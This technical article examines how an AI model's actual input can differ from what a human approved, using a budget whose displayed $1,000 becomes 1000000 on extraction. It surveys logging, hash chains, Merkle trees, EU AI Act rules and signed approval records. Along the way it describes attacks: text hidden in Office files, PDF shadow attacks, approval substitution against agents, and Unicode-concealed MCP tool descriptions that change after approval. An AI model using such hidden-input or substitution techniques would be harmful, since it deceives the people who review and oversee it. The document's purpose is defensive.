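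These files used only features that the interpreter was designed to handle. In a broader test, Li placed marked text in 17 hidden locations in Word and Excel files, and the interpreter returned none of it. It returned the text from all ten visible locations tested in Word. It doesn't yet handle text in Excel charts, headers printed on spreadsheets, or the places where PowerPoint stores text.

Li tested the render oracle on 26 slide layouts. Eight were attacks that moved a text box by about seven points, just enough to defeat the six-point rule. Six had several rows in a clear order, and 12 used features such as rotation or overlapping boxes. The oracle found the correct order in all 14 layouts that had only one correct order, including the eight attacks. The two rendering programs gave different results for only one layout, in which one box completely covered another, and Prism flagged that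 layout.

Barely perceptible text remains a problem. The standard doesn't specify when letters become too small to see, or when they blend into a background picture. In one test, text half a point high (less than a fifth of a millimeter) got past both the static interpreter and a version of the oracle that read the text stored in a rendered PDF. The actual oracle reads images instead, but Li hasn't tested it on such text.

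To measure false alarms, Li ran the checker on 193 harmless files from a collection used to test Apache POI, a programming library for Office documents. It flagged three presentations and two Word documents, or 2.6% of the files. Given the sample size, the rate for similar files could plausibly be between about 1% and 6%. Li counted all five as false alarms, although several contained real differences, such as text outside the edge of a slide.

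The two views may also have differed in files that the checker didn't flag. Li found number formats that materially change a value in 7% of ordinary spreadsheets. At that rate, about four of the 56 spreadsheets in this test would have them, but the checker flagged none. It also flagged only three of the 83 presentations, although 71% of Li's ordinary presentations had speaker notes, which many extractors include. The test collection may be unusual, or the checker may overlook some differences. A company should test the checker on its own files before relying on the 2.6% figure.

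The static interpreter takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, markitdown takes 63 milliseconds, and the render oracle takes about 12 seconds. Li used the share of ordinary files that contain text boxes or similar objects to estimate how often files in each format need the oracle.

| Format | Files that may need the oracle | Oracle time for 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | 4% | 8 minutes |
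| Word | 21% | 42 minutes |
| PowerPoint | 99% | 3.3 hours |

A company could therefore check almost every spreadsheet at little cost, but using Prism on a large collection of presentations would be much slower.

### Which total should the model receive?

If the company uses Prism to check the assistant's extractor, the budget should produce a warning about a changed value. The application could then show the manager the two versions of that cell:

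| Cell | Displayed in Excel | Text for the model |
|---|---|---|
| B9 | $1,000 | 1000000 |

Reviewing only the difference is much easier for the manager than reviewing the full extracted text. She can ask the accountant which figure is right before the assistant uses either.

If Prism replaces the extractor, the model receives $1,000, the same total the manager approved. But displayed values can be less precise than stored ones. Suppose three items cost $1,400 each. If the cells are formatted to show thousands, Excel displays each item as $1 and their $4,200 total as $4. A model that receives only the displayed values might report an addition error that doesn't exist, because 1 + 1 + 1 is not 4.

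The application could give the model both values, labeled as what Excel displays and what the cell stores. The model can then calculate accurately and explain the difference. In one of Li's product tests, the coding agent Antigravity identified both values on its own, reporting that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. The model's input would also contain a figure that doesn't appear on the manager's page, so the application should show her both values before she approves the budget.

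## Recording the exact input

If someone asks which total the model received after the department has already spent $1,000,000, comparing the page with the extracted text may no longer answer the question, because the application may have switched extractors since it produced the summary and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model. Investigators can look up what the model received only if the software recorded it at the time.

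### What the record should contain

| Item | In the budget case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source bytes | The uploaded spreadsheet and its digest | Whether the colleague uploaded the file that the manager approved |
| Extracted text | Text with a total of 1000000 | What the extractor added, dropped or changed |
| Assembled prompt | The extracted text, the question, the system instructions and the template's markers | What else the application sent |
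| Token sequence | The numbers for 100, 000 and 0, among many others | What the model received |
| Versions of the extractor, template and tokenizer | The release of markitdown in use that day | How to repeat each step |
| Model identifier | The exact model, not just the product's name | Which model received the tokens |
| Time | The moment the request began | Which approval and settings applied |

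The token sequence is the most direct evidence of what the model processed, but nobody can read it without the tokenizer's vocabulary. The other items show where the tokens came from. If the application sends page images, the record should also include the resized copies that the model received.

Suppose the company kept the spreadsheet but not the extracted text or the extractor's version. It could extract the text again, but a newer extractor that applies number formats would return $1,000. The company would then wrongly conclude that the model had received the approved total.

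A log can save space by storing digests instead of the text, but nobody can recover lost text from its digest. Storing the tokens is often practical, since a million inputs of 10,000 tokens each would take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per token.

Ordinary monitoring software may record much less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of rules for such software that is still under development, defines fields for the model's name, the messages, the system instructions and the tool descriptions. But the software should leave out the instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and developers who choose to record them may be able to shorten them. The conventions include a field for the number of input tokens but none for the tokens themselves. A company that relied on the default settings might know that a request contained 8,000 tokens but be unable to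 find out what they were.

### Four places to record the input

Software can record the input when the user uploads the file, after extraction, after the chat template has assembled the prompt, or at the inference engine (the program that runs the model). The table shows which mismatches someone could find by comparing each record with what the manager approved. It assumes the application runs the template itself and sends the result to a provider.

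| What went wrong | At upload | After extraction | After the template | At the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colleague uploaded a different file | Yes | If the text changed | If the text changed | If the text changed |
| The extractor ignored a number format | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The application added or dropped text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tokenizer lost words | No | No | No | Yes |
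| The provider changed the request | No | No | No | Yes |

A record made at the engine reveals the most, but finding where an error began requires comparing records from different points. For example, if the extracted text contains $1,000 and the assembled prompt contains 1000000, the application changed the total after extraction.

The recorder at the engine has to capture the whole sequence. Providers often store the results of processing a repeated opening, such as long system instructions, and reuse them for later requests. A recorder that logged only newly processed tokens would miss these instructions, even though they still affected the answer. OpenTelemetry counts such cached tokens as part of the input.

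A company that runs a model on its own computers can record the input at all four points. A customer of a hosted model usually can't. Many providers accept a list of messages and apply the template on their own servers, so the customer can record only the request it sent.

The provider's reported token count can help the customer check whether the provider changed the input after receiving it. If the customer has the same template and tokenizer as the provider and expects 8,000 tokens, a reported count of 6,000 suggests that the provider cut something, and a count of 8,400 suggests that it added something. This check is only partial, because different tokens can produce the same count and the customer still has to trust the provider to report the count honestly.

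### What enters after the review

The manager approves a budget file, but the model receives the budget as part of a longer text, some of which may not exist when she approves the file. The application's system instructions usually do exist by then, and they can affect how the model reads the budget, for example by specifying that all amounts are in thousands. She or a colleague can review these instructions once and record their digest.

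Many applications also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If someone later edits the document, the identifier and score won't show what text the model received, so the log should also contain the text of each passage.

The log needs an entry for every call to the model, because when an agent uses a tool, the result becomes part of the input for its next call. A coding agent that opens the budget with a script may call the model once to write the script and again to interpret the output. The first prompt might contain only the file's name, while the second contains 1000000.

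Every model has a maximum input length, and an application may drop the oldest messages or the end of a document to stay within it. If the budget's last page says "subject to board approval", the model might not receive that condition. Some applications replace older messages with a summary written by a model. If the manager corrected the total early in the conversation, the summary might leave out her correction. A reviewer can detect this only if the log contains both the summary and the messages it replaced.

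The log should label the source of each part of the prompt. An investigator can then check that the approved text appears unchanged and read everything that surrounded it. Without the labels, it may be hard to tell whether a sentence came from the budget, a retrieved document or the application's own instructions.

### When a filter changes the text

A cleaning filter can make the model's input differ from the text a human reviewed. Suppose the manager approves the extracted text, the application records its digest, and a filter then rewrites the text before sending it to the model. The digest no longer matches the model's input. The mismatch looks the same whether the filter removed a stray zero-width space or changed an amount.

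The filter therefore has to run before the review. The manager should see the filtered text, and the application should compute the digest of that text and send exactly the same text to the model. If the filter changes the text again, the application needs a new approval and a new digest. The application should also keep the unfiltered text so that an investigator can see what the filter removed.

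Monitoring software can also alter the logged copy of the input without changing what the model receives. OpenTelemetry lets developers add code that edits messages before it records them, for example to remove names. In that case, the application should compute the digest from the unedited input and mark the logged text as edited.

### Linking records in a hash chain

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can change 1000000 to 1000 without leaving a trace in the text. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by linking each record to the one before it. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the records, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the software builds the chain as follows:

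1. It chooses a fixed starting value, h₀.
2. It joins h₀ to the first record and computes the digest h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁).
3. It joins h₁ to the second record and computes h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂).
4. It continues in the same way, so that hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ) for every record.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype that uses SHA-256 and the starting value "GENESIS". A checking program recomputes the digests in order and reports the first one that doesn't match. If someone changed the total in the second record, the program would stop there.

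Conversations can split into branches when a user edits an earlier question. *VCT* (2026), a system for recording conversations with language models, links each question and answer to the previous pair on the same branch. An investigator can then follow the branch that led to a particular answer.

Someone who can change a record may also be able to recompute all the digests after it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a defense for robots controlled by language models, warns that a hash chain alone doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new one. Deleting only the latest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. AuthGuard-R therefore periodically signs the latest digest or stores it with a separate trusted service, a step called *anchoring*.

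The time between anchors determines how many records someone could rewrite. If an application makes ten requests a minute and anchors its log every hour, up to 600 records are exposed before the next anchor. *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk uses, while anchoring in a low-risk simulator can wait until the end of a mission.

In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey proposed another protection, which changes a secret key as the log grows. According to *VCT*, an intruder who breaks into the computer can't alter or delete earlier entries without detection. This works only if the software erases each old key, so a dishonest log keeper could save the old keys and use them to rewrite the log.

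### Proving that one record belongs to a log

To check an early record against the latest digest in a hash chain, a person has to process every record that follows it. In a log of a million records, this is slow and could expose other people's inputs to the person checking. A *Merkle tree* avoids both problems by combining digests in pairs. For four records, A to D, it looks like this:

```
            root
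           /    \
         AB      CD
        /  \    /  \
       A    B  C    D
```

The software hashes each of the four records, A, B, C and D. It then joins the digests of A and B and hashes the result to get AB, and does the same with C and D to get CD. Finally, it joins AB and CD and hashes the result to get the root, a digest that depends on all four records.

To prove that record C belongs to the log, the keeper provides C, the digest of D and the digest AB. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D's digest to get CD, and combines CD with AB. If the final digest matches the root, C is in the log. The proof needs only two digests and reveals none of the other records.

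Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. A proof for a log of a million records needs at most 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so 20 digests take up 640 bytes. For a billion records, the proof would need at most 30 digests, or 960 bytes. The checker also needs the record, its position in the log and the root.

The tree can also show that a growing log has kept its old records. When the log grows from four records to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root joined to the digest that covers the four new records. Anyone who saved the old root can check this with one extra digest, though other log sizes may require several.

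Hashing is fast. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle-tree system for small connected devices. The system processed more than 130,000 log entries a second and used less than 5 megabytes of memory for 100,000 records. Prompts can be much longer than log entries, so they would take more time to hash.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) logs signed tool descriptions in a Merkle tree and gives an upper bound of N × 2^−κ on the probability of undetected tampering, where N is the number of entries and κ is the security level in bits. With a million entries and κ = 128, the bound is less than one in 10³². It applies only if someone exports the Merkle roots from the system that keeps the log and preserves them.

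### Why the log needs an outside witness

A dishonest log keeper could build two Merkle trees, one for the manager in which the budget record contains 1000, and one for an auditor in which the same record contains 1000000. Both people would receive valid proofs, because each tree has its own root. They would discover the deception only if they compared the roots.

A *witness* is an outside party that receives each new root, checks that the new log extends the previous one, and then signs or publishes the root. If the manager and the auditor accept only roots confirmed by the same honest witness, they must be seeing versions of the same log. The keeper could show them different records only with the witness's help, so requiring several independent witnesses makes deception harder. A witness needs only digests, not the documents themselves.

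Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes how outsiders can monitor these logs and keep copies. The logs also issue signed timestamps for certificates. Anyone who has a timestamp can later request proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to provide it is evidence that the log has not worked correctly. An AI provider could issue similar receipts for its customers' requests.

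*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which anchors AI agents' records on a blockchain, notes that checking a cloud provider's log with the provider's own digests still requires trusting the provider. Its example is CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. That trust is not justified when the provider is a party to the dispute. Public logs and timestamping services avoid relying on the cloud provider but depend on other chosen organizations.

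### Does a log entry prove what the model processed?

Suppose the log contains a prompt with 1000000 and a witness has confirmed the root. We then know that the entry existed when the witness received the root and that nobody has changed it since. To conclude that the model processed 1000000, we also need to know that the recorder copied the prompt accurately and that the same prompt reached the model.

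A recorder in the wrong place can mislead investigators even if everyone is honest. For example, an application might log a prompt containing a budget and send it to the provider, which rejects it for being too long. The application then removes the budget's last page and sends the shorter prompt without logging it. The log now contains a page that the model never received. The application should log every attempt separately and record whether the provider accepted it.

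A dishonest recorder could write 1000 in the log while sending 1000000 to the model. The hash chain or Merkle tree would then protect the false entry. A customer who distrusts the recorder needs evidence captured outside the operator's control.

An input that isn't in the log may still have reached the model. Busy services may record only a sample of their requests, and a program can crash before it writes an entry. Numbering the entries can reveal deletions but not requests that the software never logged. A customer could compare the number of entries with the number of requests on the provider's bill, or keep a signed receipt for each request.

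Even with these weaknesses, an anchored log makes it much harder to invent a story after a dispute begins. If the application anchors its log every hour, a keeper who wanted to hide the wrong total would have to falsify the entry within that hour, probably before anyone noticed the error. The log is much weaker evidence against a company that planned the deception in advance.

### What EU law requires

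The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help to identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release, and let the organizations that use it monitor its operation. A tool that only summarizes budgets would not ordinarily count as high-risk. The full rule is on the European Commission's *Article 12* page.

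Article 12 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people from camera images, and then only the input data that led to a match. The Act's definition of input data, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, covers data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. It doesn't distinguish between a file, its extracted text and its tokens.

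The Act explicitly requires only biometric systems to record input content. But its list of required records for those systems is a minimum and doesn't limit the general duty of high-risk systems to record relevant events, which could include inputs. Article 12 leaves that choice largely to the developer and doesn't mention token sequences. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging each use of a model partly to identify inputs that cause unwanted behavior, so a developer who needs the original text to do this has a reason to keep it.

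European standards may give more precise instructions. CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a separate clause on input data only for remote biometric identification, though its general clauses on events could also cover inputs. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), neither this draft nor a related international standard was final in June 2026.

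Article 12 does not apply yet. The EU regulation of July 8, 2026 sets its starting date at December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and at August 2, 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Guides written before the change may still give August 2026.

The regulation did not change the wording of Article 12, but it affects which systems must follow it. Systems in use before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The Commission can also limit the logging duty for some products if other EU safety laws offer at least equal protection.

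Organizations that use high-risk systems have a separate duty to keep the automatically generated logs that they control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page explains. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives the minimum period as six months unless other laws set a different one. This duty doesn't give a customer access to logs that only the provider controls, and it doesn't help if the system never recorded the input.

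*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12 in high-risk work involving people. Such logs don't capture unclear responsibilities or poor oversight, which cause many serious failures. In the budget case, a log of the model's input would not show who approved the file or which view that person used.

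### The privacy cost of keeping inputs

A complete record of a model's inputs may contain medical histories, salaries, passwords and confidential contracts. OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default, partly because of privacy rules and the need to control who can read it. The EU's July 2026 regulation also confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, so a company can't treat its logging duties as permission to keep everything forever.

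One solution is to log a commitment to each input and keep the text in a separate encrypted store with its own access rules and deletion date. The company can then delete the text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers only the commitment. *AuthGuard-R* similarly recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only the evidence needed for an investigation.

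The commitment should include a long random value, so nobody can confirm a guess at a short input such as a patient's name and diagnosis. The company has to keep the random value as long as it may need to prove what the text was, and delete it along with the text.

After the company deletes its only copy, it can no longer use the log to check whether the model processed the same input the human reviewed. A customer who kept both the text and the random value could still show that the text matches the commitment. A short retention period protects people whose data appears in the log, but the company may delete the evidence before anyone discovers a mismatch.

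EU regulators can sometimes stop a company from deleting the input text. For AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents needed to assess whether the company follows the AI Act. Such an order can't recover text the company has already deleted.

### Tracing the budget total

With complete records, investigators could find the cause of the budget error quickly. The digest at approval matches the digest at upload, so nobody replaced the spreadsheet. The extracted text contains 1000000, and the record includes the release of markitdown that produced it. The assembled prompt contains the same number, with no added instruction about units. The tokens recorded at the engine decode to exactly the same prompt. The total therefore changed during extraction, and the provider passed on the changed number correctly.

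If the application had recorded only the upload, the investigators would have a file that displays $1,000 and no direct evidence that the model received anything else. If the provider had recorded only the tokens, the investigators would find 1000000 but couldn't tell whether the extractor had changed the total or the colleague had uploaded another file.

None of these records contains the page the manager saw. The approval record could include an image of it, and a signature could link that record to her.

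The log alone also wouldn't have prevented the error, because all the records correctly describe a prompt with the wrong total. But an application can use the same digests to catch some errors earlier. If the manager approves extracted text with a total of $1,000, the application can compare the digest of that text with the digest of the text about to enter the prompt, and stop if they differ.

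## Signing what was reviewed

To compare the approved text with the prompt, the application needs reliable evidence of what the manager approved. Because only she holds her private key, her digital signature can show that she signed a particular sequence of bytes, but it doesn't prove that her screen showed her what those bytes contain. Researchers described this problem long before anyone gave documents to language models.

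### What you see is what you sign

Landrock and Pedersen (1998) named the problem in *WYSIWYS?*, short for "what you see is what you sign". Both worked at Cryptomathic, a company that sells signing software. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, a system with this property can demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and lets people sign a document only if nobody has tampered with it.

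Taken literally, no system can meet the requirement. As Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, point out, a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. They propose this condition instead:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here doc is the signed sequence of bytes, F_S is everything the signer's software does to display it, and F_V is everything the software of someone who later checks the signature does to display it. The symbol ≡ means that the two displays have the same meaning, even if they don't look identical. For example, a blurry faxed order is still valid if it is complete and unambiguous. The condition has to hold at any time after signing and on any computer.

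If the model is the second reader, the budget spreadsheet fails this test, because the manager and the model get different totals from the same bytes.

Two human readers can also see different things in the same signed document. In *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, Alsaid and Mitchell discuss Word, Excel and PDF files with built-in scripts that change the displayed text after someone has signed. They also cite research in which replacing a font gave the same document a different meaning on another computer. In both cases the signed bytes stay the same, so the signature remains valid.

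### Signed PDFs that change

A signed PDF can also change because the format lets programs add to the file. *A Technique for the Detection of PDF Tampering or Forgery* (2025) explains that a program appends a signature as it would any other change, and that several people can sign the same file this way. A reader can also legitimately add comments or fill in a form later without invalidating the signature, according to *Vulnerability Report Attacks bypassing the signature validation in PDF (Shadow Attacks)* by Mainka, Mladenov and colleagues.

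That flexibility lets an attacker hide content in a PDF, have an honest person sign it, and then reveal the content through permitted changes. In *Shadow Attacks Hiding and Replacing Content in Signed PDFs*, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann tested 29 PDF viewers and found 16 vulnerable, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. Companies had already fixed the software errors behind attacks published in 2019, but the new files followed the PDF standard, which made them harder to block. The researchers also wrote a detector that can stop someone from signing a prepared file.

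Certified PDFs allow even more changes, because the person who certifies a contract may want other parties to annotate and sign it. *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that changed the visible content of certified documents without triggering a warning. One type of attack worked in 15 of 26 viewers and another in eight, and only two viewers resisted every version. The researchers helped vendors fix their software and proposed changes to the standard, so these figures don't describe today's viewers.

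A valid signature shows that the signed bytes have not changed, but it does not guarantee how they will look. Their appearance also depends on the viewer, the fonts, any scripts and, in a PDF, anything added after signing.

One remedy is to sign something that has only one appearance. Alsaid and Mitchell describe a commercial program that acts as a printer. It turns the document into an image, shows the image to the user and signs it once the user approves. The program doesn't need to parse the document's format, because Word or Excel renders the document. Images take up more space and are harder to edit or reuse, but a model that reads page images could use the same signed image as its input.

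Plain text is another option, since it has no scripts. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) presents a signing method that works directly only for documents in traditional ASCII characters. Documents with more advanced formatting would need a special language to define their layout.

### An approval record for a model's input

Approving a model's input is easier than signing a contract in one respect, because the approved text only has to reach one model, while a contract has to keep its meaning for years in every program that opens it.

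Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*) built a system with most of the necessary parts. The system is for AI agents that must ask permission before they send money, email outsiders or delete files. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already apply a similar principle. The code that authorizes a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

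An approval of a model's input can follow the same pattern, with the text in place of the payment.

| Field | In the budget case | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical form of the input | The extracted text in one fixed encoding | False alarms over harmless differences |
| Digest | The digest of that text | Substitution of another text |
| Display program and version | The review page and its release number | Doubt about how the text looked |
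| Reviewer | The manager and her public key | Approval by someone without authority |
| Model and purpose | The exact model, for a budget summary | Use for a different task |
| Expiry | 24 hours after the approval | Use after circumstances have changed |
| One-time number | A long random number | A second use |
| Signature | The manager's signature on all the other fields | Changes to the record |

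A canonical form is a single agreed way to write data that programs could write in several ways. Kodathala and colleagues use a published scheme for JSON that sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and writes each number in a standard way. These two lines contain the same data, and the scheme turns the first into the second:

```
{"total": 1000.0, "cell": "B9"}
{"cell":"B9","total":1000}
```

Every program has to follow the scheme exactly. Kodathala and colleagues examined a Microsoft toolkit that writes decimals the way Python does. Three of their five sample decimals would have produced a different digest in a checking program written in another language. The check would then reject a genuine approval, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting a false one.

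The scheme doesn't change the characters inside a text, so the two versions of é would still have different digests. If the application normalizes the text first, it has to send the model the normalized version. Otherwise, with Form KC, an approval of $109 would also cover a prompt containing $10⁹. Under the corresponding rule in the standard for signing XML documents, which Alsaid and Mitchell quote, people and programs that rely on a signature should use the transformed data it covers, not the original data.

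The manager could sign with a passkey, a private key stored on her phone or computer that signs values sent by a website. In the agent system, the phone signs a value c that combines several fields:

c = H(JCS({tag, digest, approval ID, one-time number, grant digest}))

H is the hash function SHA-256 and JCS is the canonical JSON scheme. The tag identifies the format, and the grant digest covers any standing permission that the user gives at the same time. Naming each field shows where one ends and the next begins. If the program joined the values without names, "12" followed by "3" would give the same bytes as "1" followed by "23".

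Anyone with the manager's public key can check the signature, including an auditor who trusts neither the application nor its log. But a phone doesn't display the value that a passkey signs. The manager sees a web page, and a malicious page could show her one text while the phone signs the digest of another. The signature therefore proves that her key signed a particular digest, but it proves that she saw the matching text only if the page can be trusted.

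### Checking the approval just before inference

The application, or preferably a separate program that the agent can't control, checks the record when the model is about to run:

1. It verifies the signature and confirms that the manager has authority to approve budgets.
2. It confirms that the record names this model and purpose and has not expired.
3. It puts the text for the prompt into canonical form, computes the digest and compares it with the one in the record.
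4. It looks up the one-time number and marks it as used. It does both in a single operation, so that two requests arriving together can't both pass.
5. It sends the model the text it has just checked.

If any step fails, the program stops the request. The third step catches substitution and the fourth catches reuse. The fifth ensures the model receives the copy that passed. The agent system likewise stores the approved action and executes the stored copy. If the agent submits a different version with the same approval, the system rejects it.

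The record can also include separate digests for the system instructions and the user's question, so a change to either stops the request.

Kodathala and colleagues tested their system in 27,108 scripted trials and against 609 pairs of attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The system stopped every substitution and reuse, while an approval not tied to a particular action allowed them every time. They also used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that these protections follow from the design under three assumptions, one of which is that the approval page can be trusted.

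Developers can't assume that existing software does this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten popular frameworks for running agents and could measure the link between approval and action for eight approval mechanisms. Three protected the link fully and one partly. In the other four, someone could change the action after the user had approved it. Five mechanisms would carry out an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier state of the run, because the approval had no one-time number. As far as the researchers could tell from the documentation and code, none of the frameworks produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

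### The budget under each signature

If the manager signs the spreadsheet file after viewing it in Excel, the check doesn't help, because the digests match and the model still receives 1000000.

Suppose instead that the review page shows her the extracted text, and she signs that. She now has a chance to notice the larger total before the model runs. The check then protects whatever she approved:

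| What happens after she signs | Result |
|---|---|
| The colleague uploads a revised budget | The digests differ and the request stops |
| The developer installs an extractor that returns $1,000 | The digests differ and the request stops |
| Someone reuses the approval the next month | The record has expired and its number is used |
| A payment agent tries to use the approval | The purpose differs and the request stops |
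| Nothing changes, but she overlooked the extra zeros | The request passes with the wrong total |
| The provider alters the prompt on its own servers | The request passes, because the change comes after the check |

The new extractor gives the model the same total that Excel displays, but the check still stops the request because it can't distinguish an improvement from an attack. She therefore has to approve the corrected text.

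Because frequent approvals take time, the agent system offers standing permissions as an alternative. The user signs a permission that leaves some fields free within limits, for a fixed number of uses and until a fixed date. For example, the manager could approve budgets from one department with totals up to $5,000, at most 12 times, until the end of the year. A prompt with a total of 1000000 would exceed the limit, so the application would catch the number format problem even if she never looked at the extracted text. This check requires the application to identify which number in the text is the total.

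### A display that a verifier can recompute

The display program's version in the approval record only helps an investigator who can still run that program. Schrock (2026) proposes a stronger link between the signed data and what appears on the screen in *Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts*. Schrock submitted the proposal to the IETF on September 11, 2026, as an individual draft with an intended status of informational. It is not a standard, and it expires on March 15, 2027.

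The display should be a fixed function of the signed object. If a is the approved action in canonical form and R is the display function, then R(a) is the text the reviewer should see. R has to produce the same bytes on every computer, so it can't use the clock, the language settings or anything else outside a. It reads a fixed list of fields, such as the target, amount and currency, in a fixed order and puts a fixed label before each one.

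Anyone who has the signed action can then compute R(a) and compare it with the text that the signing program reports having shown. In Schrock's example, a program displays an invoice for $1.00 while the user's key signs a transfer of $82,000. If the program recorded the false display, R(a) won't match it. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes an earlier version of this idea for XML documents, with signatures on the stylesheets that control how a document looks.

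The display function also has to make misleading characters harmless by a fixed rule and refuse any value it can't show safely. Schrock considers a refusal safer than a guess because people notice a refusal.

The signing program can add a signed statement that it displayed this text for this action. Schrock calls this a *display attestation*, although it is the program's own claim and doesn't need hardware to confirm it. An organization can require one for high-stakes actions and reject approvals that lack it.

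None of this protects against a compromised program, which can compute R(a) correctly, sign a statement that it displayed R(a), and show the user something else. Schrock states this as a remaining risk, warns that such an attack can still take little effort, and forbids developers to claim that the method eliminates it. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999) faced the same problem in *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*. They considered how to sign with a smart card connected to an untrusted computer, and had to add a separate verification server. Some Android phones can show a confirmation text through a protected part of the system, which Schrock mentions as a possible extra safeguard. The signature must cover the exact text shown, because the phone doesn't display any extra data attached to it.

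Excel could not serve as R for the budget. Its display depends on the computer's settings, and a German version shows one thousand as 1.000. The application could instead extract a few important values and display them as labeled lines:

```
Department: Facilities
Total: 1000000
Currency: USD
```

The manager would sign the data behind these lines, and an auditor could later reproduce the lines exactly from that data. The model would have to receive only the signed data. If it also received the rest of the workbook, her approval would cover only the three fields.

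### Signing a description with the transaction

Cryptocurrency users face a similar problem, because a transaction often consists of program data that few people can read. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, describes a proposal to prevent thefts like the one from the exchange Bybit. Under the proposal, the user signs a readable description together with the transaction data. The smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out the transaction, checks whether the two agree and cancels the transaction if they don't. A dishonest website therefore gains nothing by pairing a harmless description with harmful data.

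Schrock's verifier finds a mismatch only if someone runs the check, whereas the contract runs it automatically before any money moves. Both methods depend on the signer seeing an accurate display of what they are signing, which the user's wallet provides in the contract's case.

Participants in the discussion raised several objections:

- A complicated transaction needs a long description, which people may sign unread, as they do with terms of service.
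- One transaction can call several contracts, and each contract can describe only its own part.
- A description that gets a currency's name from another contract may repeat a false name.
- The extra check makes every transaction more expensive, and wallets that decode the data better might achieve the same result with less work.

Supporters replied that an application's developer knows what its data mean, while a general decoder lacks that information. They also worried that a wallet with enough software to interpret every transaction would be easier to attack. The critic who had compared the descriptions to terms of service later called that argument weaker than it had first seemed.

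Another participant suggested signing a structured statement instead of prose. The statement would name the asset, the exact amount and the recipient, and add limits such as "no other calls". Software would then check that the transaction stayed within those limits. But a transaction's effects also depend on the code in the named contracts, so a wallet would have to reject many transactions or mark them as unknown.

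Short structured fields are also more practical than prose for a model's input. A program can compare a signed total with the total in the prompt, but comparing a paragraph about the budget with the budget itself requires judgment. No blockchain controls what the model does, so the application has to enforce the result of the comparison.

### What a genuine origin shows

The person or device that created a document can also sign it. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for signed provenance records called Content Credentials. A credential contains a digest of the file and can identify its source, record edits, and list the files that went into it, called ingredients. Image and video files can contain the credential, while text and many data files need a separate file for it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply the standard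 to AI systems. The credential for a model's output can list the prompt as an ingredient.

A valid credential could show that the accountant's software created the budget spreadsheet and that nobody has changed it since. If the extractor issued a credential for its text and listed the spreadsheet as an ingredient, an investigator could see which program converted the spreadsheet to text. The credential for the summary could then point to the prompt.

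These credentials record where the text came from, not whether it matches Excel's display, so they could all be genuine even though the manager saw $1,000 and the model received 1,000,000. Whoever signs the output's credential also claims that the prompt was an ingredient, and that claim is only as reliable as the signer.

Signed photographs have the same limitation. A camera can sign a picture of a contract, and the original's credential stays valid even if the application later shrinks the picture until the model can't read the footnotes. Provenance is most useful against forgeries, such as a false budget sent by an impostor.

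### Descriptions that change after approval

Tool descriptions need the same protection as documents because they are part of the model's input. In the Model Context Protocol, a server sends the user's application a name and a description for each tool. The application typically shows them once in an approval window and then includes them in the model's input on every turn.

Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, found that the protocol does not require the approval window to match the bytes that the model receives. The protocol also does not require the user to approve a tool description again after it changes. A server can announce that its list of tools has changed, but the announcement is meant to make the application fetch the new list, which the application can do without asking the user.

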